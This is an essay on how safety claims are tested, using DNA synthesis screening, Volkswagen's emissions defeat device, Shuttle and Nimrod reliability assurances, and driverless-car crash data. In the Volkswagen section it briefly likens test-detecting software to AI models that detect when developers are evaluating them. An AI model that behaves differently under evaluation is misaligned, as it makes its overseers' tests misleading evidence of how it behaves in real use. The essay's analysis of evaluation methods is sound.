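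The policy also replaces the old self-declarations with outcome tests, in which NIST will try to defeat both the screening software and the suppliers. Suppliers need testing too because a company can have excellent software and still ship an order that the software flagged. NIST has yet to write the standards that suppliers must meet, and its duties depend on available funding. According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*, Drew Endy of Stanford University told the magazine that the move from voluntary to verified screening is real progress, but that NIST has a lot to do in a short time with uncertain funding. The tests ordered in 2023 never got as far as having a method, so it is too early to count the new ones as evidence.

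The policy only partly fixes the weakness that the MIT test exposed. Screening companies will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, who may see a pattern that no single provider could. But the policy doesn't cover buyers without federal money or suppliers that serve only them. Esvelt made the same complaint to *Science*, although he welcomed the policy and hopes it will lead companies to screen everyone.

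Only Congress can extend the screening duty to the whole US market. In January 2026, Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill that would make providers screen orders and customers (Mondaq, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*). It would cover every provider that sells to US customers and set up audits and adversarial tests, according to Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. The House has a second bill, and NTI wants Congress to combine the two.

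DNA manufacturers are among those asking for such a law. In June 2026, several of their leaders and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The AI companies have an interest because their models may make it easier to design a pathogen, but an attacker would still have to obtain the DNA.

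### Whether 80% coverage is enough

The consortium's estimated 80% is a share of the market. It is easy to confuse with IFP's proposed goal for 2030, which is for more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers. The first doesn't imply the second, because a few big companies can supply most of the world's DNA while dozens of small ones sell the rest unchecked. Even if 80% of the roughly 200 gene synthesis providers screened, an attacker could order from any one of the 40 or so that didn't.

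The usual objection to partial coverage is that one provider's failure can undermine everyone else's work. Gammack, who heads a DNA company that screens orders, argues this in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* makes the same point about countries, since customers could take their orders to places with looser rules.

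IFP replies that the objection is only about whether a provider blocks the order. Screening may also deter people from trying and can help police find those who do. Its example is LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter for tracking stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities where fewer than 2% of cars had LoJack, because thieves could not tell which ones did. Likewise, if attackers do not know which providers screen orders, they risk an investigation every time they place one.

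IFP's writers and the biosecurity specialist Rocco Casagrande modelled an attacker's attempt to order DNA as a series of steps, each with its own probability. The attacker may be deterred, may find a provider that does not screen, may get an order past one that does, or may fail and try again. In the model, screening has almost no benefit when only a few providers do it, and the benefit rises quickly only once coverage passes 50 to 60%. The writers chose 80% as an ambitious target and say that nothing special happens at exactly 80%.

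A simplified version shows how much the result depends on what happens after a provider refuses an order. Suppose 80% of providers screen, and those that do catch 90% of dangerous orders. An attacker who picks a provider at random gets the DNA on the first try 28% of the time. If failure has no consequences, they can keep trying until they succeed. If each failure has an even chance of ending in arrest or making them give up, they eventually succeed 44% of the time. If only one failure in ten stops them, they succeed about 80% of the time. This supports IFP's emphasis on deterrence and policing, but it also means that 80% coverage is not enough if providers refuse suspicious orders and tell nobody.

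All of this assumes that the attacker doesn't know which providers screen. Anyone who knows of one that doesn't can go straight to it, and IFP accepts that its argument fails if such providers are easy to identify. It therefore opposes public lists of companies that screen. The new US policy would make non-screening providers easier to identify, because researchers with federal money must be able to find out which suppliers are certified. Some uncertainty would remain, since a supplier without a certificate may still screen. The comparison with LoJack is also imperfect, because reducing car thefts is a success even if some thieves get away, whereas a single successful attacker could start a pandemic.

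Reaching 80% would take more than US and European laws. By IFP's count, the United States has 25% of gene-length providers, China 33% and the European Union 11%. If every provider in the United States and the EU screened and nobody else did, coverage would be 36%, well below the level at which screening has much benefit in the model. Adding China brings it to 69%, and about a third of the remaining companies would still have to join to reach 80%. Some already screen voluntarily. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) expects others to follow if access to the US market depends on screening. IFP knows of at least one German provider that adopted a premium screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US research grants.

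Detection is further from the target than coverage is. IFP wants 90% of providers to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests, but only one of 38 detected a hazard in the MIT test. If providers still performed like that, screening would stop very few attackers even if every company in the world did it. NIST's planned tests could show how much US suppliers have improved, but not how many people the risk of an investigation deters, because testers with official approval have no reason to fear one.

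## Diesel cars: a product that recognised the official test

Carmakers, unlike DNA suppliers, have long had to pass an official outcome test before they can sell a car in the United States. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits the pollutants in car exhaust, including nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. To certify a diesel model, the manufacturer puts a car on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that let the wheels turn while the car stands still. A driver follows a published schedule of speeds while instruments analyse the exhaust. The main schedule, FTP-75, covers 18 kilometres in 31 minutes and never exceeds 91 km/h. The limit for the diesel cars in this case was 0.043 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre.

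The official emissions test is better evidence than most assurances have, because it measures the pollution itself. Yet EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports that Volkswagen sold diesel cars from model year 2009 onwards that passed the test but emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of pollution on the road.

Every official check took place on rollers in a laboratory, including the tests of whether cars with at least 50,000 miles on them still complied. US rules required road measurements for heavy trucks but not for cars.

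### Three cars on ordinary roads

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research organisation, paid West Virginia University to measure emissions from diesel cars on American roads. The study was small, with an award of about $69,000 (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016). The European Commission's research centre had already found that diesel cars in Europe emitted on average four to seven times the legal limit on its test routes.

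Thompson, Carder and colleagues tested three diesel cars, two rented and one borrowed from a private owner, for *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014). They used portable instruments in each car to measure the concentration of nitrogen oxides in the exhaust and the exhaust's flow rate. Multiplying the two gives grams per second, and dividing the total grams emitted by the distance driven gives grams per kilometre, the same unit as the legal limit. They drove five routes in and around Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco, and took one car on a round trip of nearly 4,000 kilometres to Seattle.

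The researchers withheld the makes, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies the two worst cars as Volkswagens. They had the same engine and different emission controls. One stored nitrogen oxides in a trap and periodically broke them down, while the other injected a urea solution into the exhaust to neutralise them. The third car also used urea. Dividing the average results by the limit gives these multiples:

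| Conditions | Volkswagen with trap | Volkswagen with urea | Third car |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTP-75 in the laboratory | 0.5 | 0.4 | not tested |
| Highway, Los Angeles | 14 | 8 | 1.1 |
| City, Los Angeles | 23 | 19 | 1.6 |
| Hills near Los Angeles | 35 | 16 | 9.5 |
| City, San Diego | 34 | 16 | not tested |
| City, San Francisco | not tested | 19 | 1.2 |

Thompson and colleagues summarise these results as 15 to 35 times the standard for the first Volkswagen and 5 to 20 times for the second. They describe the third car as at or below the standard except in the hills. This description is slightly generous, because the car's averages were a little above the limit on every route. Repeat runs in the two cities, however, fell both above and below it.

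The instruments, the cars or the driving could have explained the results. The researchers checked the instruments against the laboratory equipment of the California Air Resources Board (CARB). On the FTP-75 test cycle, the portable instruments read about 19% lower for nitrogen oxides than the laboratory equipment, so they were more likely to understate emissions than to exaggerate them. The cars showed no fault codes, and both Volkswagens were well within the limits on the official cycle in CARB's laboratory.

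Hard driving better explains some of the figures. The hill route climbed about 1,000 metres, and even the third car did badly there. But the Volkswagens emitted 23 and 19 times the limit on the Los Angeles city route, which closely followed the streets that engineers had originally used to design the official cycle. They also had an advantage on the road, because the researchers started every route with a warm engine, whereas FTP-75 includes a cold start, when emission controls work poorly. The urea-equipped Volkswagen had emitted about 97% less than the standard even on US06, an official laboratory cycle with sharper acceleration than any of the road routes.

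### What three cars could prove

Three cars were enough to refute the claim that a low laboratory result meant low emissions on the road. One clear exception refutes a general claim, provided the car is not broken, and the laboratory results had ruled out that possibility. Cars of the same model also share their design and software, so a design fault in one is likely to affect thousands of others.

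The same three cars could not show how much American diesels polluted as a whole. Even if they had been a random sample of diesel models, two bad results out of three would be compatible with anything from 9% to 99% of models being bad, at 95% confidence. They were not a random sample, because ICCT had asked for particular emission controls. Thompson and colleagues therefore limited their conclusions to the three vehicles. ICCT (2014) later combined data from 97 trips and more than 140 hours of driving by 15 diesel cars in Europe and the United States. These data cover far more conditions, but an estimate for a national fleet would still have to weight each model by its sales and by how and where people drive it.

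The study also did not prove that Volkswagen had broken the law. The limits applied to the laboratory cycles, and both cars had met them on FTP-75. US law forbids a "defeat device", a feature that weakens emission controls in normal driving without an accepted reason such as protecting the engine from damage, but the researchers did not allege one. They suggested that one urea-equipped car did so much worse than the other because of an undersized catalyst, different control settings, or a smaller dose of urea so that drivers could refill the tank less often.

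### From the discrepancy to the admission

Volkswagen gave its own account of the cause in the statement of facts that it agreed with the US Justice Department as part of its guilty plea. Such statements are negotiated and leave things out, but a company has little reason to invent admissions this damaging.

In 2006, Volkswagen engineers designing a diesel for the American market concluded that they could not meet the new emissions limit with a car that enough people would want to buy. They wrote software that recognised the published driving schedules used in the official test. When the software detected a test, the car ran in a mode that met the limit. The rest of the time, its emission controls were much less effective. Some engineers objected, but a senior manager told them to continue and not to get caught.

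In 2012 parts of the exhaust system began to fail in customers' cars. Engineers suspected that the software was mistaking road driving for a test and keeping the cars in test mode, which strained parts not built for it. To reduce these false alarms, they made the software also check the angle of the steering wheel, which nobody turns during a test on rollers. Volkswagen added this check to existing cars through a software update in about 2014, and told regulators and customers that the update would improve the cars.

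Volkswagen employees learned of the West Virginia results in March 2014. By late April an internal presentation had set out the fines the company could face if regulators found the software. CARB, working with EPA, asked for an explanation, and managers decided to appear cooperative while concealing the cause. In October 2014 employees blamed driving patterns and technical problems. The company offered software and hardware fixes, and in December it began a recall. The recall did not close the gap between laboratory and road emissions, and CARB kept testing the cars and asking more specific questions.

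The regulators made progress when they threatened to withhold the certificates Volkswagen needed to sell its 2016 models. On August 18, 2015, managers approved a script that would still conceal the software at the next day's meeting with CARB. At the meeting, an employee ignored the script and explained that some cars treated their exhaust differently on rollers than on the road. On September 3, a manager formally admitted to both regulators that Volkswagen had used a defeat device, and on September 18 the EPA made the violation public.

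Volkswagen's admission came about 17 months after a clear outcome test. The road measurements had shown early on that something was wrong, but not why, and Volkswagen used the uncertainty to offer one innocent explanation after another. CARB could refuse approval until the cars performed properly on the road, without having to disprove each explanation.

CARB was less careful with Volkswagen's larger diesels. In January 2015 it refused to approve the 2016 cars with 3.0-litre engines until Audi, the Volkswagen subsidiary that had developed the engine, assured it that they did not have the same problem. Audi employees did so in a presentation on March 24, and CARB approved the cars the next day. The assurance was false, because these cars also had a defeat device. It reduced the dose of urea on the road so that Audi could fit a smaller tank and leave more room in the boot.

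After the September admission, CARB stopped relying on such answers. It added screening tests for defeat devices to the standard cycles and ran them on an Audi A6 and a Volkswagen Touareg with the larger engine (CARB, 2015). On November 2, EPA accused Volkswagen of a second violation. The company denied it that day, but on November 19 Audi's representatives conceded that the cars had an undisclosed device that met the legal definition of a defeat device.

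According to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, the scheme covered about 590,000 cars in the United States.

### Road tests and their margin

A diesel car may pollute less in the laboratory than on the road for two reasons. Engineers may have tuned it for the speeds and temperatures in the test and neglected other conditions, or its software may detect the test and change how the car runs. The two problems need different remedies, which matters for judging the two options that a European Commission working group was already considering when the West Virginia study came out.

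One option was to keep testing in the laboratory but generate a new driving schedule at random for each test. Engineers could no longer tune a car to one known schedule, and software could not recognise the test by that schedule. But the car would still be on rollers with its steering wheel straight, which Volkswagen's updated software used to recognise a test.

The other option was to test cars on the road with portable instruments. This removes the rollers and most of the cues associated with them. In principle, software could still check for signs of the instruments, such as the extra weight, but passengers and luggage add weight too. The European Union chose this option, and from September 2017 new models had to pass a road test as well as the laboratory test.

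Road results vary more than laboratory results. On the same highway route, the Volkswagen with the trap emitted 0.41 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre in one run and 0.81 in another, when it met evening traffic and its soot filter was cleaning itself. The EU therefore let cars exceed the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road, at first by up to 110%, and later reduced this allowance. Instrument error can justify only part of the original 110%. In the West Virginia comparison, portable and laboratory readings differed by about 19% on the American test cycle and 5% on the European one. The portable instruments may be less accurate on a bumpy road, but probably not by enough to account for the rest.

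Even so, the first European margin was strict enough to catch the cars in this case. It allowed 2.1 times the European limit of 0.08 grams per kilometre, or 0.168 grams. Both Volkswagens averaged at least twice that amount on every California route they drove. The third car would have exceeded 0.168 grams only in the hills.

Regulators in the United States kept their laboratory cycles and added to them. On September 25, 2015, EPA announced that it would screen cars for defeat devices, and CARB told manufacturers to expect enhanced tests of diesel cars. Road measurement also spread to other makes. *On-Road and Chassis Dynamometer Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Passenger Cars*, by Besch, Chalagalla and Carder, compared laboratory and road emissions for five Jeep and Ram diesels made by Fiat Chrysler.

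### When the tested object can detect the test

More laboratory tests would not have exposed Volkswagen, because the software made the cars behave differently on the test rollers. Even 299 tests without a failure would have ruled out a failure rate of 1% or more only for cars on rollers.

A test is therefore evidence of how a product behaves in normal use only if the product cannot detect the test, or if someone also measures its behaviour in normal use. The same applies to anything that can react to signs of a test, including AI models that detect when developers are evaluating them.

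Testers will find it hard to show that a product cannot detect a test, because they have to think of every possible cue. A regulator who had disguised the driving schedule in 2014 might easily have overlooked the steering wheel as a cue. Measuring how a product behaves in use does not require such foresight. The West Virginia researchers did not know that the software existed, but they found its effect by comparing the same cars in the laboratory and on the road.

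Measurements of a product in use can still mislead if they cover too few of the conditions in which it is used. On the trip to Seattle, the urea-equipped Volkswagen averaged six times the limit, but it stayed below the limit on flat stretches of highway with the cruise control on. A researcher who had tested it only on those stretches would have concluded that it met the limit. Exhaust is fairly easy to measure well because a car emits it on every kilometre, so a few days of varied driving produce plenty of data.

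## The Space Shuttle and the Nimrod aircraft: assurances about rare disasters

A claim that a spacecraft will almost never kill its crew is much harder to check than a claim about car exhaust, because each flight gives only one result and the first bad result is a disaster. NASA, the US space agency, made such a claim for the Space Shuttle, which carried crews into orbit from 1981 to 2011. In January 1986, the Shuttle Challenger was destroyed on the programme's 25th flight, and all seven people on board died.

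The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the presidential commission that investigated the accident, wrote *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* as an appendix to its report. He found that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 flights to 1 in 100,000. The working engineers gave the higher figures and the managers the lower ones. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

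The engineers' figure roughly matched the failure rate of past rockets. NASA's range safety officer had counted nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, of which 121 failed, or about 1 in 24. Many of those were early flights of new designs, so Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer estimate for a mature rocket. Special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not as low as 1 in 1,000. The Shuttle used two such rockets, which doubled the risk that one would fail on a given flight.

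NASA officials replied that these rockets had carried no people, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. The officials also said that crewed programmes relied on engineering judgement, not numerical probabilities. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* reports that NASA ranked possible failures by their worst consequence and seldom calculated how likely they were. Feynman asked why, if judgement was to replace statistics, the managers' judgement differed so much from their own engineers'.

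### What 24 safe flights proved

Before Challenger's last flight, the Shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss. By the formula for clean tests, that rules out only a loss rate above about 12% per flight. To support the managers' figure at 95% confidence, NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss. The safe flights also did little to settle the disagreement between managers and engineers, because 24 safe flights in a row were likely on either estimate:

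| Chance of loss per flight | Chance of 24 flights without a loss | Chance of two or more losses in 135 flights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 8% | almost certain |
| 1 in 100 | 79% | 39% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.8% | about 1 in 11,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.98% | about 1 in 1.1 million |

The 1 in 10,000 figure comes from the Los Angeles Times article *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*, which quotes a NASA director giving it as the agency's estimate before Challenger. Both of the managers' estimates were wrong. The programme ended in 2011 with two losses in 135 flights, or 1 in 68. If the risk had stayed constant, its 95% interval would run from about 0.2% to 5% per flight, which includes the engineers' estimate and excludes both of the managers'.

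The risk changed over time, and on the early flights it was probably worse than even the engineers thought. *Shuttle Risk Progression* describes how NASA's safety staff, after 30 years of flights, calculated the risk at successive stages of the programme. They used a probabilistic risk assessment, a model that combines the probabilities of many separate failures into one figure for the whole vehicle. collectSPACE reports the results as a 1 in 9 chance of disaster on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next 16, the last of which was Challenger's. If those figures are right, NASA had only a 7% chance of completing the first 24 flights without a loss.

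These figures depend on a model whose makers knew how both Shuttles had been lost, so nobody could have calculated them in 1985. They are barely compatible with the 24 safe flights. A study for NASA immediately after the Challenger accident estimated the risk at 1 in 78, according to the Los Angeles Times. Feynman put it at around 1% and said it was difficult to be more accurate.

### How damage became evidence of safety

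NASA had more evidence about the Shuttle's safety than its 24 successful returns. On several flights, hot gas had eroded or blown past the O-rings, the rubber seals in the joints of the solid-fuel boosters.

After one such flight, officials had to decide whether the next Shuttles were safe to fly. The gas had eaten a third of the way through the seal's radius. In an experiment, a seal had failed only when technicians cut it a full radius deep. Officials therefore claimed "a safety factor of three".

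Feynman explained the mistake with a bridge. Engineers may design a bridge to carry three times its expected load, as a reserve against heavier traffic or flawed steel. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing. The designers of the O-rings had not meant them to erode at all. The erosion showed that NASA did not understand what was happening, so nobody could say that the erosion would stop at a third next time.

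NASA had a mathematical model of the seal erosion, but it was fitted to scattered data. Some measurements were twice what the curve predicted and others half, so erosion twice as deep as predicted would not have been surprising. Depth was also an incomplete measure of the danger, because gas had blown past seals without eating through them.

The Shuttle's main engines had a similar history. Under the original rule, engineers could certify an engine for a given time only if two sample engines had each run for twice as long without failing. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which has the same rule for aircraft engines, counts a cracked turbine blade as a failure. When cracks appeared in the Shuttle's blades, NASA set the limit at 1,375 seconds of full-power running, the earliest time at which anyone had found a crack. This dropped the factor of two and ignored that the crack could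 have formed any time after the previous inspection, at 1,100 seconds.

The final change was to count only a completely broken blade as a failure. Feynman said that by this definition no engine had yet failed. This shows what can happen when testers define failure after seeing the results.

NASA's argument about the blades was better than the one about the O-rings. Cracks take time to grow, so Feynman accepted that replacing every cracked blade between flights might prevent any from breaking in flight. Three engines had run for about 3,000 seconds with a few cracked blades, and no blade had broken off. But this was a small sample, and the FAA was considering allowing cracks only in thoroughly tested materials under familiar conditions, requirements the Shuttle's engines did not meet. Damage is evidence of a safety margin only if engineers understand its cause and have measured how fast it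 can grow.

### A failure rate of one in a billion hours

Aviation regulators ask for a much lower risk than NASA's managers claimed. For civil airliners, a catastrophic failure of a critical system should occur less than once in a billion hours of operation. Such a strict limit is reasonable because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft may fly around 100 million hours in 30 years. At one failure per billion hours, a single critical system would have about a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe somewhere in the fleet during that time, and each aircraft has many such systems.

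Computers control more and more of these systems, but researchers concluded in two 1993 papers that nobody could show by testing that the software was this reliable. By the rule of three, it takes three billion hours without a failure to support a failure rate below one in a billion per hour at 95% confidence. That is about 340,000 years for one computer, or 34 years for 10,000 running at once. If anyone corrected the software during that time, the testers would have to start again because the correction might have introduced a new fault.

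In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli worked out a stricter case, in which the chance of failure over a ten-hour flight is one in a billion. At that rate, a single test unit would take an average of 1.14 million years to fail. They noted that testers can rarely run more than ten units at a time because such systems are so expensive.

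Prior evidence about the system could in principle fill the gap. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated how much engineers would need. In their example, a program should have an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, and it has passed 1,000 hours of tests. For an observer with no prior knowledge, those tests would justify even odds of only another 1,000 hours without failure. In one version of the example, an observer who reaches even odds of a million hours must have put the chance at 46% before the tests began, so the tests raise it by just four percentage points.

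Such a belief needs good evidence, and one source is the developer's record. If a method of writing software has produced a sufficiently reliable product all n times it was used, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will do so again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, there is still about an 8% chance that the next product falls short. Even this figure assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing way to measure that similarity.

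Redundancy protects software less than it might seem to, because programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program and the computer follows the majority, so that a mistake in one version does no harm. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independent programs would have. In more reliable software, testing may not reveal these joint failures. If two versions fail together once in ten million hours, testers could run the system for 100 years and probably never see it happen.

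A mathematical proof that the software meets its specification is further evidence, but the specification may not describe the real world correctly. Combining all these sources gives more confidence than any one of them. Littlewood and Strigini judge the improvement still too small to reach one in a billion.

Littlewood and Strigini suggested designing systems that do not need extremely reliable software. British nuclear guidance told engineers to assume that safety software would fail at least once in every 10,000 times it was needed, however good it seemed, which forced them to add separate protection. Eighteen years later, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini held that their main point was still right. Faster computers let testers simulate far more hours of operation, but testers then had to worry about whether the simulation was right. They also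 denied having set a fixed numerical limit for all software, because the limit depends on the system and on what evidence people can collect about it.

### The Nimrod safety case

Because nobody can test for such rare failures directly, engineers in several British industries write safety cases. According to the Health Foundation's *Using safety cases in industry and healthcare*, the argument in a safety case should show that its authors have identified all the risks, put suitable controls in place, and arranged to monitor whether the controls work. The evidence may include outcome tests of individual parts. Regulators and outside experts can then examine how the authors got from the evidence to their conclusion. OpenAI has also used safety cases.

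The method's best-known failure involved the Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF). On September 2, 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had leaked onto a very hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* lists design flaws from 1969, 1979 and 1989 that contributed to the fire.

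The Nimrod had a recently completed safety case, which concluded that the aircraft was safe. BAE Systems, a defence manufacturer, and a Ministry of Defence team drew it up between 2001 and 2005, with the technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The safety case cost more than £400,000.

The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led the independent inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* in October 2009. He called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that the safety case left 40% of the risks open or without proper controls, including the one that destroyed XV230. It did not deal with the lack of fire suppression in a compartment where fuel could reach hot pipes. The engineers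 and aircrew at the Nimrod's home base, who knew the aircraft best, took no part in the work, and few knew the safety case existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation.

According to Haddon-Cave, quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, the people involved were careless because they assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after flying successfully for 30 years. NASA's managers had reasoned the same way from 24 flights. Thirty years is a much longer record, but the aircraft had aged, the RAF had begun to use it more heavily, and fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had already been a warning.

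Haddon-Cave nevertheless recommended keeping safety cases. He concluded that a competent one would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of XV230. He wanted the RAF and its regulator to write them in-house, briefly and in plain language, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He also proposed calling them "risk cases", so that writers would focus on managing risk instead of assuming safety. In his statement *Nimrod Review* (2009), he welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations. The Military Aviation Authority's *MASSC*, a manual on safety cases for military aircraft, now discusses the Nimrod's failure as an example of common pitfalls.

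### Whether safety cases work

Nancy Leveson, one of the two researchers behind the experiment with 27 programs, is probably the most prominent critic of safety cases, according to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025). Her main objection is that they encourage confirmation bias, because people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. She wants engineers to look for ways the system could become dangerous.

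Haddon-Cave agreed with much of this and described many military safety cases as self-fulfilling prophecies. The railways had this problem too. The inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had already heard that auditors of railway safety cases followed "paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

Defenders reply that these are faults of bad safety cases. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* draws this lesson from the Nimrod, citing Haddon-Cave's conclusion that a proper safety case would have saved the aircraft. But that conclusion supports Leveson about as well as it supports the defenders. The Nimrod needed competent people to search for fire hazards and ask the ground crew about leaks, and they could have done so without writing a safety case. A safety case adds a written chain of reasoning that an outsider can challenge, which is valuable only if somebody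 competent has the job of challenging it. Renaming it a "risk case" will not achieve that, because a contractor whose customer wants the aircraft to look safe on paper has the same incentive to write a reassuring one.

Neither side has much data. *Safety Cases*, written by researchers in the field, asks how far, and under what conditions, the method meets its users' needs, and how anyone could measure this. Until someone compares projects with and without safety cases, the evidence about the method is mainly expert opinion and accidents. A completed safety case is therefore process evidence. It shows that people have made an argument, but a reader still has to judge whether the argument is right.

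### What can be tested before a disaster

Engineers can test components to destruction before they risk a crew. Feynman wrote that aircraft engines are usually developed by testing the materials first, then parts such as bearings, and then the whole engine. Faults are easy to find and correct at each stage. NASA had designed the Shuttle's main engine all at once, so when blades cracked, it was hard to find out why, and a remedy could mean redesigning the engine. Component tests will still miss failures caused by the way parts interact. Each part of the Nimrod's fuel system might have passed its own test without revealing that fuel could run onto a hot pipe.

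Precursors are the lesser faults that come before a disaster, such as eroded seals and fuel leaks. They happen far more often than the disaster itself, so a short record can refute a claim about them. Suppose NASA had declared in 1981 that hot gas would damage a seal on no more than one flight in 100. If that were true, damage on three of the first 24 flights would have had a probability of only about 0.2%. NASA could have rejected the claim, and grounded the Shuttle, before anyone died. Estimating the rate of lost Shuttles from the rate of damaged seals is much harder, because it requires knowing how often damage leads to disaster. But a manager who claims a risk of 1 in 100,000 must at least explain why precursors are so common.

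Outsiders can also check an organisation's earlier predictions. NASA designed the shuttle's main engine to last for 55 missions, but its engineers had to replace one high-pressure pump every three or four missions' worth of running and another every five or six, about a tenth of the intended life at best. NASA's managers again claimed a 1 in 100,000 chance that an engine would cause a mission to fail, while the agency's own engineers estimated 1 in 300. Because NASA had overestimated the life of its pumps about tenfold, outsiders had little reason to trust the managers' figure, which nobody could test. Such optimism is common in the industry. Cross and Vesely report in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* that new rockets have failed on early flights significantly more often than risk assessments predicted, because the assessments usually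 model a mature vehicle. A buyer can correct for this by starting a risk estimate from the record of other new rockets.

The last check is whether bad news reaches the people who give the assurance. Feynman suggested that the managers may have exaggerated their figure to protect NASA's funding, or may have believed it, which would mean that they hardly communicated with their own engineers. An inspector can check this by listing faults that engineers and mechanics already know about and counting how many appear in the documents that managers sign. At the Nimrod's base, an inspector would soon have found that hardly anyone had heard of the safety case.

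Feynman found one part of the Shuttle programme that handled bad news well. After the software developers had finished their own checks, a separate group tested the programs as a suspicious customer would. It treated every error as serious and investigated how it had arisen. These tests had found only about six errors in the software's whole history. That number is reassuring only if the testers would have caught most of the errors present. NASA could have measured how many they caught by planting some for them to find. Feynman nonetheless rated the checking system as of the highest quality. Managers had recently suggested cutting back the tests, arguing that they were no longer necessary so late in the Shuttle's history.

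## Driverless cars: a safety claim checked against crash records

The Shuttle flew 135 times in 30 years, too few flights to check a claim about very rare disasters. Driverless taxis now cover millions of miles a week in American cities. They crash often enough to measure a crash rate, their operators must report the crashes to the federal government, and police already record how often human drivers crash on the same streets. When a company claims that its cars are safer than human drivers, outsiders can compare the two crash rates, although deaths are still too rare for the comparison to work well for them.

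### 275 million miles without a death

In *Driving to safety*, written for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars must drive to support a claim that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. The human rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

The method is the formula for clean tests, with one mile as the trial and p as the chance of a death in any mile. Solved for n, the number of miles without a death, it becomes:

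n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

With p at 0.0000000109, n is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. A single death during that driving would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

It takes many more miles to show that a fleet is slightly better than human drivers. RAND estimated that showing a 20% improvement would take 5 billion miles. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the safer fleet about 44. Chance alone can easily move a count of 44 by 10 or 11, so the difference would be barely detectable. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such estimates rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. This is a fair objection for fleets with very few deaths, but it doesn't affect the 275-million-mile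 figure, which comes from the exact formula.

Another objection is that RAND assumed nothing was known about the car's safety beforehand. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher's post to a system safety mailing list, argues that nobody would develop such a car without taking many precautions, so the useful question is how much the miles driven add to existing confidence in it. This approach is more realistic, but an outsider then has to judge the developer's earlier evidence, which is often harder to check than a count of miles.

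RAND concluded that test driving alone could not prove driverless cars safe before they went on sale. In 2016, the developer with the most test miles had driven about 1.3 million.

### Waymo's figures

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. About 92 million of these were in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. Waymo compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas:

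| Crashes with | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The counts are calculated from the percentages and differences Waymo publishes. The intervals account for chance variation in Waymo's count but treat the rate for human drivers as exact, which is reasonable because that rate is based on billions of miles.

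The advantage varies a lot by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had 404, and 7 with pedestrians instead of 93. The reduction was smaller for rear-end collisions, with 88 instead of 169, and these now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

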